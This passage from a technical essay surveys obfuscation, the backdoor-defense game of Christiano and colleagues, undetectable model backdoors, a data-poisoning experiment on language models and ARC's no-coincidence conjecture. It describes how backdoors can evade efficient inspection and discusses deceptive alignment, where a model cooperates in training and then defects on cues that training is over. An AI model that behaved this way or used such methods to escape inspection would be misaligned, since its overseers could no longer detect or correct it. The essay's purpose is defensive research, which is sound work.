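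*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) describes a different kind of opacity that also relies on cryptography. In its example, a network learns to output the remainder when gˣ is divided by p, for fixed numbers g and p and an input x. Recovering x from the output is the discrete logarithm problem, for which cryptographers know no efficient method on ordinary computers. If the last layer keeps only the bits that the output needs, no known efficient method can decode x from that layer's activity either. This hides the input, but an interpretability researcher could still explain the network by discovering that it computes powers and remainders.

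ARC is also interested in the difference between two mechanisms by which a single program can reach the same output. For example, an AI model might predict that a camera will show a smiling person because a person will be there, or because someone will have tampered with the camera. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the hope that an efficient algorithm can always tell sufficiently distinct mechanisms apart on a given input.

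The post's author knew of no clear counterexample. The closest was Fermat's test for prime numbers, which picks a random a and checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime n passes for every a. So does 561, which isn't prime (it is 3 × 11 × 17), but it passes for a different reason, which involves a lucky relation between its factors. Better tests can distinguish such numbers from primes, but there is no obvious way to derive those tests automatically from Fermat's. The author gave "maybe a 20% chance" that some formal version of the hope is true and strong enough to rule out camera tampering.

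iO does not refute this hope. Suppose a program outputs 1 whenever test a or test b succeeds, and someone obfuscates it. An efficient algorithm that says which test succeeded on a given input certainly exists, because one can just run the two original tests. But another program might combine tests c and d that succeed on the same inputs overall and divide them up differently. Padded to the same size and obfuscated, the two programs are indistinguishable, so no general method can recover the original division from the code. Having an efficient way to separate mechanisms in each program is therefore compatible with having no efficient way to derive it from the program.

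### Whether the mechanism is still there

There is a good case that an obfuscated Karatsuba multiplier still uses Karatsuba's method. The obfuscator started from that method, and the new code gives correct products because the old code did. Nappa calls this kind of rewriting semantic diffusion because it spreads a computation over different states and encodings without removing it. On this view, the method is still in the code but is spread too widely for anyone to recognise it.

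There is also a case for saying that the obfuscated code does not use Karatsuba's method. No efficient test can distinguish it from obfuscated long multiplication. If "using Karatsuba's method" means having an identifiable structure in the code, it is hard to see what the claim means when no efficient examination can support it. The point is clearer with the exponential-time obfuscator of Barak and colleagues, which returns the first circuit on a fixed list that has the right behaviour, and so turns both multipliers into the same circuit. The method that circuit uses can't depend on which multiplier it was made from.

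So preserving a program's behaviour is not enough to preserve its mechanism. When the obfuscator is efficient, there is better support for the claim that some of the mechanism survives. Goldwasser and Rothblum's result implies that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, a reader with unlimited time could learn something from the obfuscated code about which circuit went in, for at least some pairs of equivalent circuits. The original mechanism can therefore leave a trace in the code that no efficient finder can use. It seems right to say that the mechanism survives if we mean what the code contains, and that it is lost if we mean what anyone could feasibly learn from the code.

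### The record of the obfuscation

An explanation of O(K) exists, and whoever ran the obfuscator could have written it down. It consists of the original circuit K, the obfuscator's random choices r, and an explanation of K, which might point out that K's last gate combines a bit and its negation with OR. The verifier reruns the obfuscator on K with r, confirms that the result matches the given circuit gate for gate, and then checks the explanation of K. Each step is efficient. The whole explanation has polynomial length because the obfuscator can't use more random bits than it has time to read.

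This record amounts to a proof, provided that the obfuscator never changes a circuit's behaviour. The definition in *Unclonable Cryptography with Unbounded Collusions and Impossibility of Hyperefficient Shadow Tomography* requires this. If the obfuscator occasionally made mistakes, a dishonest developer could search for random choices that turn K into a circuit with an exception, and offer those choices as the record.

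Correctly guessing that the circuit is an obfuscated K does not help an inspector much, because confirming the guess by this route requires r. Recovering r means inverting the one-way function f(r) from the previous section. Komargodski, Moran and colleagues study this connection between obfuscation and one-way functions in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation*.

The exception in O(E) also has a short explanation, the input s. Anyone who has s can run the circuit on it once and see that the output is 0. O(K) and O(E) each have a short explanation, but no efficient finder can reliably produce it from the code.

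The circuit R is harder to explain. With a random y, it almost certainly always outputs 1, and a record can trace O(R) back to R. But R itself still needs an explanation, and there may be no short proof that none of the 2¹²⁸ seeds produces y. If every constant circuit had a short explanation that a perfectly reliable verifier would accept, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The best available explanation of R may be that a random y was extremely unlikely to be an output of the generator. That is enough for a heuristic explanation of the sort ARC wants, and it leaves hardly any surprise. However, the same reasoning would give the wrong answer about E until someone pointed out s.

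All this assumes that somebody kept the record. For an ordinary network, the closest equivalent is its training history, the full account of how it got its weights. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes watching training for the same reason.

### What sampling still reveals

Obfuscation leaves every output unchanged, so anyone can still measure a program's average behaviour by running it. A million random inputs are enough to estimate how often the program outputs 1 to within about 0.1 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. If none of those runs outputs 0, one can be equally confident that no more than about three in every million possible inputs do. Obfuscation does not change these figures, although it makes the program take much longer to run. A network's accuracy can be estimated in the same way, given fresh and representative data.

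This test will almost certainly miss the exception in O(E). At n = 128, the probability that a million random inputs include s is about 3 × 10⁻³³. An exception that rare doesn't matter if the program only ever receives random inputs, but it does matter when somebody who knows s can choose the input, as the bank's customers can once they have paid the consultancy.

ARC wants explanations for cases like this. Its post on its research gives the rule that one should never assume untested inputs behave like tested ones, so low loss on 100 random inputs is no reason to conclude that the average loss is low. Obfuscation therefore causes the most trouble where sampling is least able to replace an explanation.

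### Asking for less

The argument counts against a finder and verifier that must be right about every circuit, including deliberately obfuscated ones, but it may not count against a less demanding standard.

One could require the verifier to reject fewer circuits, but relaxing the requirement too far makes explanations pointless. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* notes that if a verifier needs to reject only most random circuits, and those circuits behave like random functions, the verifier could run each circuit on a few inputs and ignore the explanation. Such a verifier would accept both O(K) and O(E).

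Another option is to relax what the explanation has to answer without extra advice. An ARC researcher says in the 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that a single explanation, roughly as long as the network, should be enough to answer typical questions about it, but a very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. This would seem to let an explanation of O(E) leave out s. Someone who asks what the circuit does on that particular 128-bit input might have to supply up to 128 further bits, which is the length of s. An explanation could then meet the standard and still give no warning of the exception to anyone who doesn't already know where to look. That may be tolerable for a network that nobody has tampered with, but it would not have protected the bank.

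## A theorem on detecting hidden exceptions at run time

An inspector who has to approve the circuit E before anyone uses it must find one secret input among 2ⁿ. Monitoring E while it runs is easier, because the monitor only has to check whether the current input is the exception. Everyone knows that E should output 1, so an output of 0 reveals the exception. Monitoring is harder when nobody knows the correct output in advance, as with most useful programs.

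*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, by Christiano and colleagues, models the monitor's job as a game and works out which kinds of function a monitor can protect. If iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient monitor can protect polynomial-size circuits. It cannot do noticeably better than a coin flip, even with the full code and the input on which the program misbehaves.

### The rules of the game

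An attacker plays a game against a defender. Both know the class of functions the game uses, such as all circuits up to a certain size. Each function in the class takes n bits and returns 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and a function f from the class.
2. A referee draws an input x* at random from D. This input is the trigger.
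3. The attacker sees x* and chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f at x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The referee flips a coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a fresh random input x. On tails, the defender receives f* and x*.

The defender sees the complete code of the function, can run it on random inputs from D, and must say which pair it received. If the coin comes up tails and f* breaks the rules, the defender wins automatically. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

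### Why the attacker can't choose the trigger

If attackers could pick the trigger, they would take two functions that disagree on a single input and toss a coin to decide which to call the original. The rules don't define either function as normal, so the defender could only guess which was the original.

Drawing the trigger at random isn't enough if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and the class consists of password checkers, each of which outputs 1 on its own password and 0 on everything else. An attacker who knew x* could let f be the checker whose password is x*, and let f* be a checker with some other random password. This removes the exception at x* instead of adding one there, and the two checkers disagree on only two inputs. On heads, the defender gets a checker with a random password and an unrelated random input. On tails, the defender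 gets practically the same thing, because x* has nothing to do with the password of f*, so no amount of computing can reveal the change.

Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose a password before the referee draws x*. Any altered checker that disagrees with f at x* must output 1 there, unless x* happens to be the password of f. So the defender can reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input, and will be wrong with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

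### Defence by relearning

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters, meaning that for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those inputs, some function in the class produces that assignment. For password checkers it is 1, because no checker outputs 1 on two inputs. For neural networks it is similar to the number of weights, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post that accompanied the paper.

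Write d for the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d.

The defence relearns the function from a sample large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains no exceptions. Suppose d is 1,000 and f* disagrees with f on one input in ten million. The defender runs the given function on two million random inputs. A classical algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth can then use this sample to predict the function's value on a new input, with an error rate of at most d divided by the sample size, here 0.05 per cent. The chance that the sample contains any input on which f and f* disagree is at most one in five. If it contains none, the algorithm predicts the value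 of f, even if the defender was given f*.

One chance in five is too high, so the defender repeats the procedure with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority answer differs from the function's output on the given input, the defender rejects. With these numbers, the defender provably wins at least 99.85 per cent of the time.

No defender can do much better against the following strategy. The attacker takes d inputs that the class shatters, gives d − 1 of them probability ε each, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The attacker then chooses f's values on the d − 1 rare inputs by coin flips. If the trigger is one of these inputs, the attacker reverses only the value there. The result is another set of coin flips, so the defender can't tell it from the original. In the example, this limits every defender to about 99.995 per cent.

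Besides relearning, Christiano and colleagues analyse another way to replace a strange function with a more normal one. The defender picks a function at random from the class, and each function's probability falls exponentially with the number of inputs on which it disagrees with the given function. This works almost as well as relearning, with an extra logarithmic factor in the error.

### Defence in polynomial time

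The algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time. A practical defender needs a faster learner, and for some classes there is one.

A class of functions is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if an efficient algorithm can learn any function in it from random examples. For any distribution of inputs, the algorithm must with high probability produce a program that is wrong on only a small fraction of them. Its running time may grow only polynomially as the allowed error or chance of failure shrinks. Efficient defence similarly requires the defender to win with probability at least 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, provided that ε is smaller than one over some polynomial in n and 1/δ.

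Every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The proof uses the relearning defence again, with the efficient learner in place of the slow one.

The converse fails, although the known counterexample is artificial. It uses 2ⁿ functions whose outputs come from a huge table of random bits. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal f* to choose, and a defender who always accepts will win. But a random table has no pattern for an efficient learner to find. Christiano and colleagues also give a version in which the attacker has legal moves. Each function may have one special case, written openly in its code, and the defender checks whether the given input is that case. In both versions the functions need access to the random table, which takes exponential space. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions would allow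 a version that runs efficiently without the table.

### A punctured pseudorandom function

For polynomial-size circuits, the attacker can use obfuscation. The construction starts from a pseudorandom function, which is a family of functions F_k, one for each secret key k. Without k, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the outputs of F_k from those of a truly random function.

The standard construction, by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, is a binary tree with the key k at its root. A pseudorandom generator turns each key into two new ones, for the left and right branches. To evaluate the function, one starts at the root and reads the input bit by bit, going left for each 0 and right for each 1. The key at the end of the path gives the output.

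The owner of k can "puncture" it at one input by making a new key that works everywhere else and reveals nothing about the value at that input. As Boneh, Lewi and Wu explain in *Constraining Pseudorandom Functions Privately*, the new key consists of the keys in the tree that branch off from the path to that input. For a function with three-bit inputs punctured at 101, these are the keys for the branches 0, 11 and 100. The first covers the four inputs that start with 0, the second covers 110 and 111, and the third covers 100, which leaves out only 101. For 128-bit inputs, 128 keys cover all but one of the 2¹²⁸ inputs.

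A punctured key of this kind shows anyone who reads it which input is missing, so the attacker also needs an obfuscator O.

The attacker makes all inputs equally likely, picks a random key k, and sets f = O(F_k), where F_k outputs a single bit. After seeing the trigger x*, the attacker punctures k at x* and writes a program that uses the punctured key on every other input. On x*, the program outputs a stored bit, 1 − F_k(x*), which is the wrong answer. Obfuscating this program gives f*, which disagrees with f only on x*, so ε is 2⁻ⁿ.

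The proof uses a third function, f̃, which nobody plays in the game. It is an obfuscation of the same program with the correct bit F_k(x*) stored instead of the wrong one. Then, with suitable padding,

(f, x) ≈ (f, x*) ≈ (f̃, x*) ≈ (f*, x*).

The first two pairs have exactly the same distribution, since x and x* are random inputs drawn independently of k. Next, f and f̃ are obfuscations of two programs that agree on every input, so iO makes them indistinguishable. Finally, f̃ and f* differ only in the stored bit. If an efficient algorithm could distinguish them, one could store a candidate bit in the program, obfuscate the program and run the algorithm on the result to recognise the true value of F_k(x*) from the punctured key, which puncturing rules out.

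The first and last pairs are the two that the defender might receive in the game, so no polynomial-time defender can do more than negligibly better than guessing at random. Such a defender has the program, the trigger and the wrong answer, but without k it cannot distinguish the right answer from a random bit.

A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game. A class whose functions can each be written in R bits contains at most 2^R functions, so it can't shatter more than R inputs. Polynomial-size circuits therefore have polynomial VC dimension, while ε is exponentially small, so the function's other outputs contain more than enough evidence to detect the exception. The only obstacle is the computing time needed to use that evidence.

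The programs for f and f̃ are another example of two mechanisms that no efficient general method can tell apart by examining their obfuscated code. Both programs give the same answer on x*, but the first computes it while the second looks it up.

### Reading the depth of a leaf

Relearning uses only the function's outputs and ignores its code. For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that instead examines how the tree processes the given input, without running the tree on any other input.

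A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the path to a leaf tests 10 different bits, a uniformly random input reaches that leaf with probability 2⁻¹⁰. The defender counts the different bits tested on an input's path and rejects the input if there are too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,024 leaves and the defender wants to be right at least 99 per cent of the time. The defender rejects if the path tests 17 or more bits. A random input reaches any given leaf that deep with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁷. There are at most 1,024 such leaves, so the probability of reaching any of them is below 1 per cent, and honest pairs nearly always pass.

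Now consider a trigger x*. Every input that matches x* on all the bits f and f* test when run on x* reaches the same two leaves, so f and f* disagree on all of those inputs. If f tests a bits and f* tests b, these inputs make up at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in 20 billion, a + b must be at least 35. Since the trigger is random and the attacker chose f without knowing it, a is nearly always 16 or less. In that case b is at least 19, so the defender rejects.

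The whole check takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. By contrast, algorithms that learn decision trees generally need a number of examples at least proportional to the tree's size. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it exploits the function's structure in this way.

It is unclear how far the idea extends. One might try to protect logical formulas by checking whether the given input produces an unusual combination of signals at some gate. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. With four input bits, the original is "x₄ AND x₃", and the altered version is

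((x₁ OR x₄x₂)x₂ OR x₄x₃)x₃,

where writing two terms side by side means AND. The altered formula simplifies to "x₁x₂x₃ OR x₄x₃", so it disagrees with the original only on the input 1110. The same pattern works for any number of bits, and there is always exactly one exception. Yet each gate in the unsimplified formula receives every possible combination of signals at least one time in eight on random inputs, so none of them looks unusual at the trigger. After simplification, the exception is obvious, because the term x₁x₂x₃ (in general, all the bits but the last) is almost never true on a random input when there are many bits.

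A defender might therefore rewrite a formula before checking it. For general circuits, the obfuscation theorem implies that no efficient rewriting works in every case. Christiano and colleagues leave the question open for circuits of logarithmic depth, which are equivalent to polynomial-size formulas. If a certain problem about cube roots is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn these formulas, so an efficient defence would make them the first natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

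### Inspecting a model without an input

Christiano and colleagues give the defender an input because an earlier result had shown how hard inspection is without one. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who pays a company to train a model. For certain simple training methods, the company can add a backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect, even with all the weights and the training data. The company follows the prescribed method exactly and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof relies on standard hardness assumptions rather than iO, but it doesn't cover training deep networks.

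The same paper describes a way to neutralise some backdoors at run time by adding random noise to each input before the model processes it. The client must know roughly how much an attacker would alter an input. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can prepare a different alteration, and enough noise to stop a large alteration may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

Moitra and colleagues also consider an inspector without fresh inputs, and their models may fail on half of all new data instead of on one rare trigger. Their result described earlier assumes iO, but they also prove a weaker one that needs no unproven assumptions. For any polynomial limit on the inspector's running time, a developer with a larger polynomial amount of time can produce models that fit their training data, and the inspector can't reliably tell the nearly perfect ones from the nearly useless ones. This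 would hold even if P = NP. The result is weaker because another inspector with a higher polynomial limit might succeed.

### Triggers that enter through training data

The attackers discussed so far can write the altered function or tamper with the training procedure. Many real attackers can only slip bad examples into someone else's training data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't create the barrier that obfuscation does.

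Suppose a rule separates triggers from ordinary inputs and influences training only through the labels of the examples. If the attack works, the trained model responds correctly to new triggers and new ordinary inputs, so the training procedure has learned the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. An attacker cannot install a rule this way if no efficient procedure can learn it.

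Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacked models were 86 to 94 per cent accurate on new lists under the easy rule, and the defender's models were 85 to 93 per cent accurate. Under the hard rule, both stayed at about 50 per cent. The attacked models still got 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples right, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. A rule with only 16 weights is too small to be cryptographically secure, and the experiment shows only that this kind of training fails to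 learn it.

The central proof is short and looks sound, but it assumes that the defender starts with a representative set of labelled triggers. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the defender has no such examples and must judge a trigger the first time it appears. Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access doesn't by itself provide these examples and that an attacker can make them hard to get. When only the attacker knows the trigger, most of the difficulty is in getting the examples.

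### Deceptive models and random triggers

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training but stops cooperating when it finds cues that training is over. In the analogy, D is the training distribution, f is a model that always cooperates, f* is a deceptive one, and x* is an input on which f* stops cooperating.

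ARC argues that ε should be small compared with 1/d. Otherwise the deceptive behaviour would have appeared often enough for training to remove it, at least if the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of weights. The relearning theorem therefore seems to imply that a defender with enough computing time would win.

ARC doesn't expect relearning to work against deceptive models, and its reasons are convincing. Relearning works because the referee draws the trigger at random, so the defender's samples will probably miss it. A deceptive model's trigger instead depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is still in training. A new model trained on the old one's outputs may also become deceptive, for the same reasons as the first. Other ways of making the function more "normal" might also favour deceptive models. Christiano and colleagues find mechanistic defences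 more promising, because they might detect the mechanism by which a model recognises that it is in training. There are very few examples of such defences so far.

The obfuscation theorem doesn't carry over directly either. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense that no theorem covers. The attack also depends on a secret key. In a talk on the paper, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) points out that a defender who knew the key could win.

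ARC suggests several changes that might make the game a better model of deception. One would require f to be learned from a dataset. Another would let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, much as a model might need careful reasoning to recognise that training is over. The rules could also limit the attacker's computing time, or let the defender see every step of the attacker's computation.

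## How explanation conjectures exclude obfuscated programs

Because of obfuscation, no efficient finder and verifier of explanations can be right about all circuits, so any conjecture that circuits have explanations must claim something weaker. ARC has published two such conjectures. Its no-coincidence conjecture requires that an explanation exist, but not that anyone could find it. Its matching sampling principle concerns estimates of a network's average output, and ARC has made the most progress on a version that covers only networks with random weights.

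### The no-coincidence conjecture

In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC turns Gowers's informal principle into a statement about reversible circuits. These have as many output bits as input bits, and every gate has an inverse, so no two inputs give the same output. For a reversible circuit C on 3n bits, let P be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that

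- for every C that has property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

ARC suggests defining a "random" circuit as n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three wires chosen at random and is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 invertible functions on three bits. ARC doesn't think the exact distribution matters much, as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs thoroughly.

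With n = 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and 2²⁰ of its inputs (about a million) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each of these inputs would have one chance in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 of them to do so. The probability that none does is about

(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^(−1,024),

or roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. For general n, it is about e^(−2ⁿ).

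Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, which is clear from its gates. ARC expects every circuit with property P to have some structure that accounts for it, though usually a less obvious one.

The figure of e^(−2ⁿ) is only an estimate, because random circuits are not truly random permutations. The conjecture could not be true if more than 1 per cent of random circuits had the property, so it matters that the property is provably rare. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) cites a proof by Gay and co-authors that a random reversible circuit's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. If the outputs are close enough to independent for every pair of inputs, the number of inputs that violate the property at n = 10 averages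 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 32. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance that a circuit has no such inputs to about one in a thousand.

ARC made the coincidence so extreme in order to rule out luck. At n = 10, it takes about 21,000 bits to specify one of ARC's random circuits, so there are about 2^21,000 of them, and many will still have the property by chance. This isn't a problem for the conjecture, because V has time to try all million inputs. At n = 20, there are about 2^186,000 circuits, and each has a chance of about 2^(−1,500,000) of having the property, so we wouldn't expect even one lucky circuit. In general, luck is a plausible explanation only when a circuit's description is about 2ⁿ bits long. V may then take time polynomial in 2ⁿ, which is enough to check every input.

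ARC first tried simpler versions of the conjecture. One was about ordinary circuits that always output 1, but many natural kinds of random circuit mostly compute constant functions, so a circuit that always outputs 1 would not be a coincidence that needs explaining. Property P also prevents V from succeeding just by testing a few inputs, because finding an input that violates P takes about 2ⁿ tries even in a typical random circuit.

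### What the wording leaves out

The conjecture does not require a finder. V must accept a suitable π when given one, but π may be as hard to find as the seed of a pseudorandom generator. The earlier results about finders and obfuscated circuits are therefore compatible with the conjecture.

V may also accept circuits that lack the property, as long as they are rare enough that it still rejects 99 per cent of random circuits. ARC gives an example in which such mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n bits with no discernible structure. Whether an input ending in n zeros is an offender then depends only on its middle n bits. For n = 10, that leaves 1,024 separate chances of an offender instead of a million, and the probability that there are none, so that the circuit has the property, is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V must accept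 an explanation for the circuits that do have the property, and the only explanation may be that the first n bits don't matter. Since this is equally true of the other 63 per cent, V accepts those too.

The same tolerance covers circuits with hidden exceptions. Someone could alter a circuit with property P so that one secret input violates the property, then obfuscate the result. Such circuits make up a vanishingly small share of random circuits, so V may accept all of them. The conjecture could therefore be true without protecting the bank in the earlier example from the consultancy's backdoor.

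### Why 100 per cent would be too much

If V instead had to reject every circuit without the property, whatever advice it received, any π it accepted would be a proof that the circuit has the property. ARC points out that this stronger conjecture is equivalent to the doubtful claim that NP = coNP.

Property P belongs to coNP because a single offending input is enough to refute it. To see that it is as hard as anything in coNP, take an ordinary circuit B with n input bits and one output bit. Build a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves everything unchanged if B(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if B(x) = 0. When z starts as all zeros, it stays that way if B(x) = 1 and becomes all ones if B(x) = 0. So the new circuit has property P exactly when B never outputs 1, which means that B is unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote has "satisfiable" at this point. That must be a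 slip, since both the construction and the claim of coNP-hardness require the opposite.)

Deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is as hard as any problem in coNP. If a verifier never wrongly accepted a circuit, every problem in coNP would therefore have short, checkable proofs, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, every circuit with property P has a short proof that it does, which V can check.

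*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) uses an extra assumption to push the figure of 99 per cent closer to 100. A false positive is a circuit that lacks property P but that V accepts with some advice. Because finding an offending input is an NP-complete problem, there is an efficient translation that turns every false positive into a circuit without P and every other circuit into one with P. A stricter verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and its translation, each with its own advice. Circuits with P still pass, because their translations also have P, but a false positive passes only if V wrongly accepts its translation too.

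Roughly speaking, the extra assumption is that at least some fixed fraction of false positives fail the second time. If that fraction were one half, seven rounds would reduce the error rate from 1 per cent to less than one in 10,000. But each round can raise the running time and the length of the advice to a higher power, so the rounds can't be repeated until no errors remain. In the discussion under the post, an ARC researcher noted that if each round added little enough running time and advice, repetition would eliminate errors altogether, because there are only exponentially many circuits, and would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC thinks an easy proof of that equivalence is unlikely.

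The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. In *refuting NCP*, another sceptic expects the principle to hold for many roughly compressible systems, for "dumb reasons", but not in general. However, the conjecture is true if NP = coNP, so a disproof would also show that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ, which would be a major result. A proof may also be out of reach. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of set theory, because one probably can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A refutation that relies on cryptographic assumptions is probably the most anyone can hope for.

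### Planted circuits

If the conjecture also required an efficient finder, it would be much easier to argue against. The following argument shows how, but it depends on an unproven premise.

It is easy to write a program that has property P and whose outputs look random. The program divides the 3n-bit strings into group A, which contains those ending in n zeros, and group B, which contains all the others. It first shuffles each group separately, using pseudorandom permutations with secret keys. It then swaps each string in A with the string in B that differs from it only in the last bit, and finally shuffles each group again with new keys. Every input from A moves to B at the swap and stays there, so the program has property P. Someone who can only run the program will hardly ever notice, because even a truly random permutation sends an input from A back to A only once in 2ⁿ times.

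The unproven premise is that one can also disguise the program's code, so that the resulting "planted" circuits are computationally indistinguishable from random reversible circuits. When V is run on the output of any efficient finder, it accepts at most 1 per cent of random circuits, because no advice works for the other 99 per cent. If the premise holds, it must also accept at most about 1 per cent of planted circuits, even though all of them have the property, so the finder fails on practically all the others.

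The record of a planted circuit's construction, including the keys and all the random choices, could still serve as its explanation. V can check this record by repeating the construction, as with the record of an obfuscation. This never leads V to a wrong answer, because the construction only produces circuits with the property. So planted circuits would refute a conjecture that explanations can be found efficiently, but not one that they merely exist.

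iO isn't enough to establish the premise. It makes the obfuscated versions of two equivalent circuits hard to tell apart, but both may look quite unlike a random circuit. If obfuscated circuits are easy to recognise, V can accept all of them without any explanation and still reject 99 per cent of random circuits. The argument needs a disguise that makes a structured circuit look as if someone had drawn its gates at random.

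### Obfuscation by local mixing

Research on obfuscating reversible circuits is relevant to whether such a disguise is possible. In *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues propose making many small random changes to a circuit, each of which preserves what it computes. For example, every gate they use is its own inverse, so inserting the same gate twice in a row doesn't affect the circuit's output. They compare the process to heating a physical system until its original arrangement disappears.

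The construction starts with an easier problem, obfuscating random circuits, where the obfuscator only has to hide which of two equivalent random circuits it received. It then uses this obfuscator to build one for all circuits, however structured. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* describes this as a reduction from the worst case to the average case.

The construction relies on a new assumption called split-circuit pseudorandomness. Suppose we split a circuit C into two parts, C₁ and C₂, and insert a random circuit R followed by its inverse between them. R and its inverse cancel out, so the whole circuit still computes the same function as C. But each half, C₁ followed by R and the inverse of R followed by C₂, now computes a function that looks random. We then replace each half with a much longer circuit, drawn at random from those that compute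 the same function as that half. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two new halves, joined together, from a long circuit drawn at random from all those equivalent to C.

Canetti and colleagues also find it plausible that all but a short segment of such a random equivalent circuit looks like an entirely random circuit. The complete circuit can't always look random, because anyone can run it and may recognise the function. But planted circuits compute functions that look random, so for them it is a small further step to suppose that the complete circuit looks random too.

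The evidence for all this is thin. Gowers, whose principle ARC's conjecture formalises, proved in 1996 that polynomially many random gates make a circuit's outputs on any few inputs nearly independent. He also implicitly conjectured that random circuits look like random permutations to anyone who can only run them. Both ideas concern what a circuit computes, whereas split-circuit pseudorandomness concerns its code. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption could be false with no efficient way to show it, because nobody knows how to draw a random circuit equivalent to a given one. Still, ARC was right not to conjecture that explanations can be found efficiently, since that would be true only if the whole approach failed.

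### Circuits that might have no short explanation

Even the claim that an explanation exists could fail, but the circuit R from the hidden-exception argument doesn't refute it. There may be no short proof that R always outputs 1, and one can build a reversible circuit with property P on the same principle by letting B(x) = 1 exactly when the generator maps x to y. But V doesn't require a proof and can accept the same heuristic explanation for this circuit as for R. It will then also accept the rare circuits for which y does come from a seed, which the conjecture permits.

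A circuit selected by an extremely long search is a harder case. The exponential-time obfuscator of Barak and colleagues returns the first circuit on a fixed list that computes a given function. Suppose it receives a circuit with property P and returns one with no other recognisable structure. The new circuit has P because it is equivalent to the old one. V cannot efficiently confirm this equivalence, and there may be no short proof of it. V also cannot assume the equivalence, since the same claim could be made about any random circuit.

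ARC would have to claim that the new circuit also has some structure that V can check. That may be true, and ARC thinks an explanation only slightly longer than the circuit should always be enough. But Gowers's principle gives little reason to expect a coincidence to have a short explanation, especially if producing the coincidence took an exponentially long search. Anyone looking for a counterexample might start with circuits of this kind.

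### The matching sampling principle

Property P is a test case. In practice, ARC wants to estimate a network's average output over random inputs. Averaging the outputs on n random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by n. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC conjectures that an algorithm that works from the weights can do at least as well in the same time.

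In the full statement, the network's input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x, and M_θ(c, x) is the output of a network with architecture M and weights θ. For every architecture, there must be an estimator G such that every θ has an advice string π, at most proportional to θ in length, with

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

Here E_c and E_x are averages over random c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. G may take no longer than running the network about 1/ε² times. Without the context, π could simply contain the answer, since a single average easily fits into it. The context prevents this because π is too short to hold a separate average for each of a huge number of contexts.

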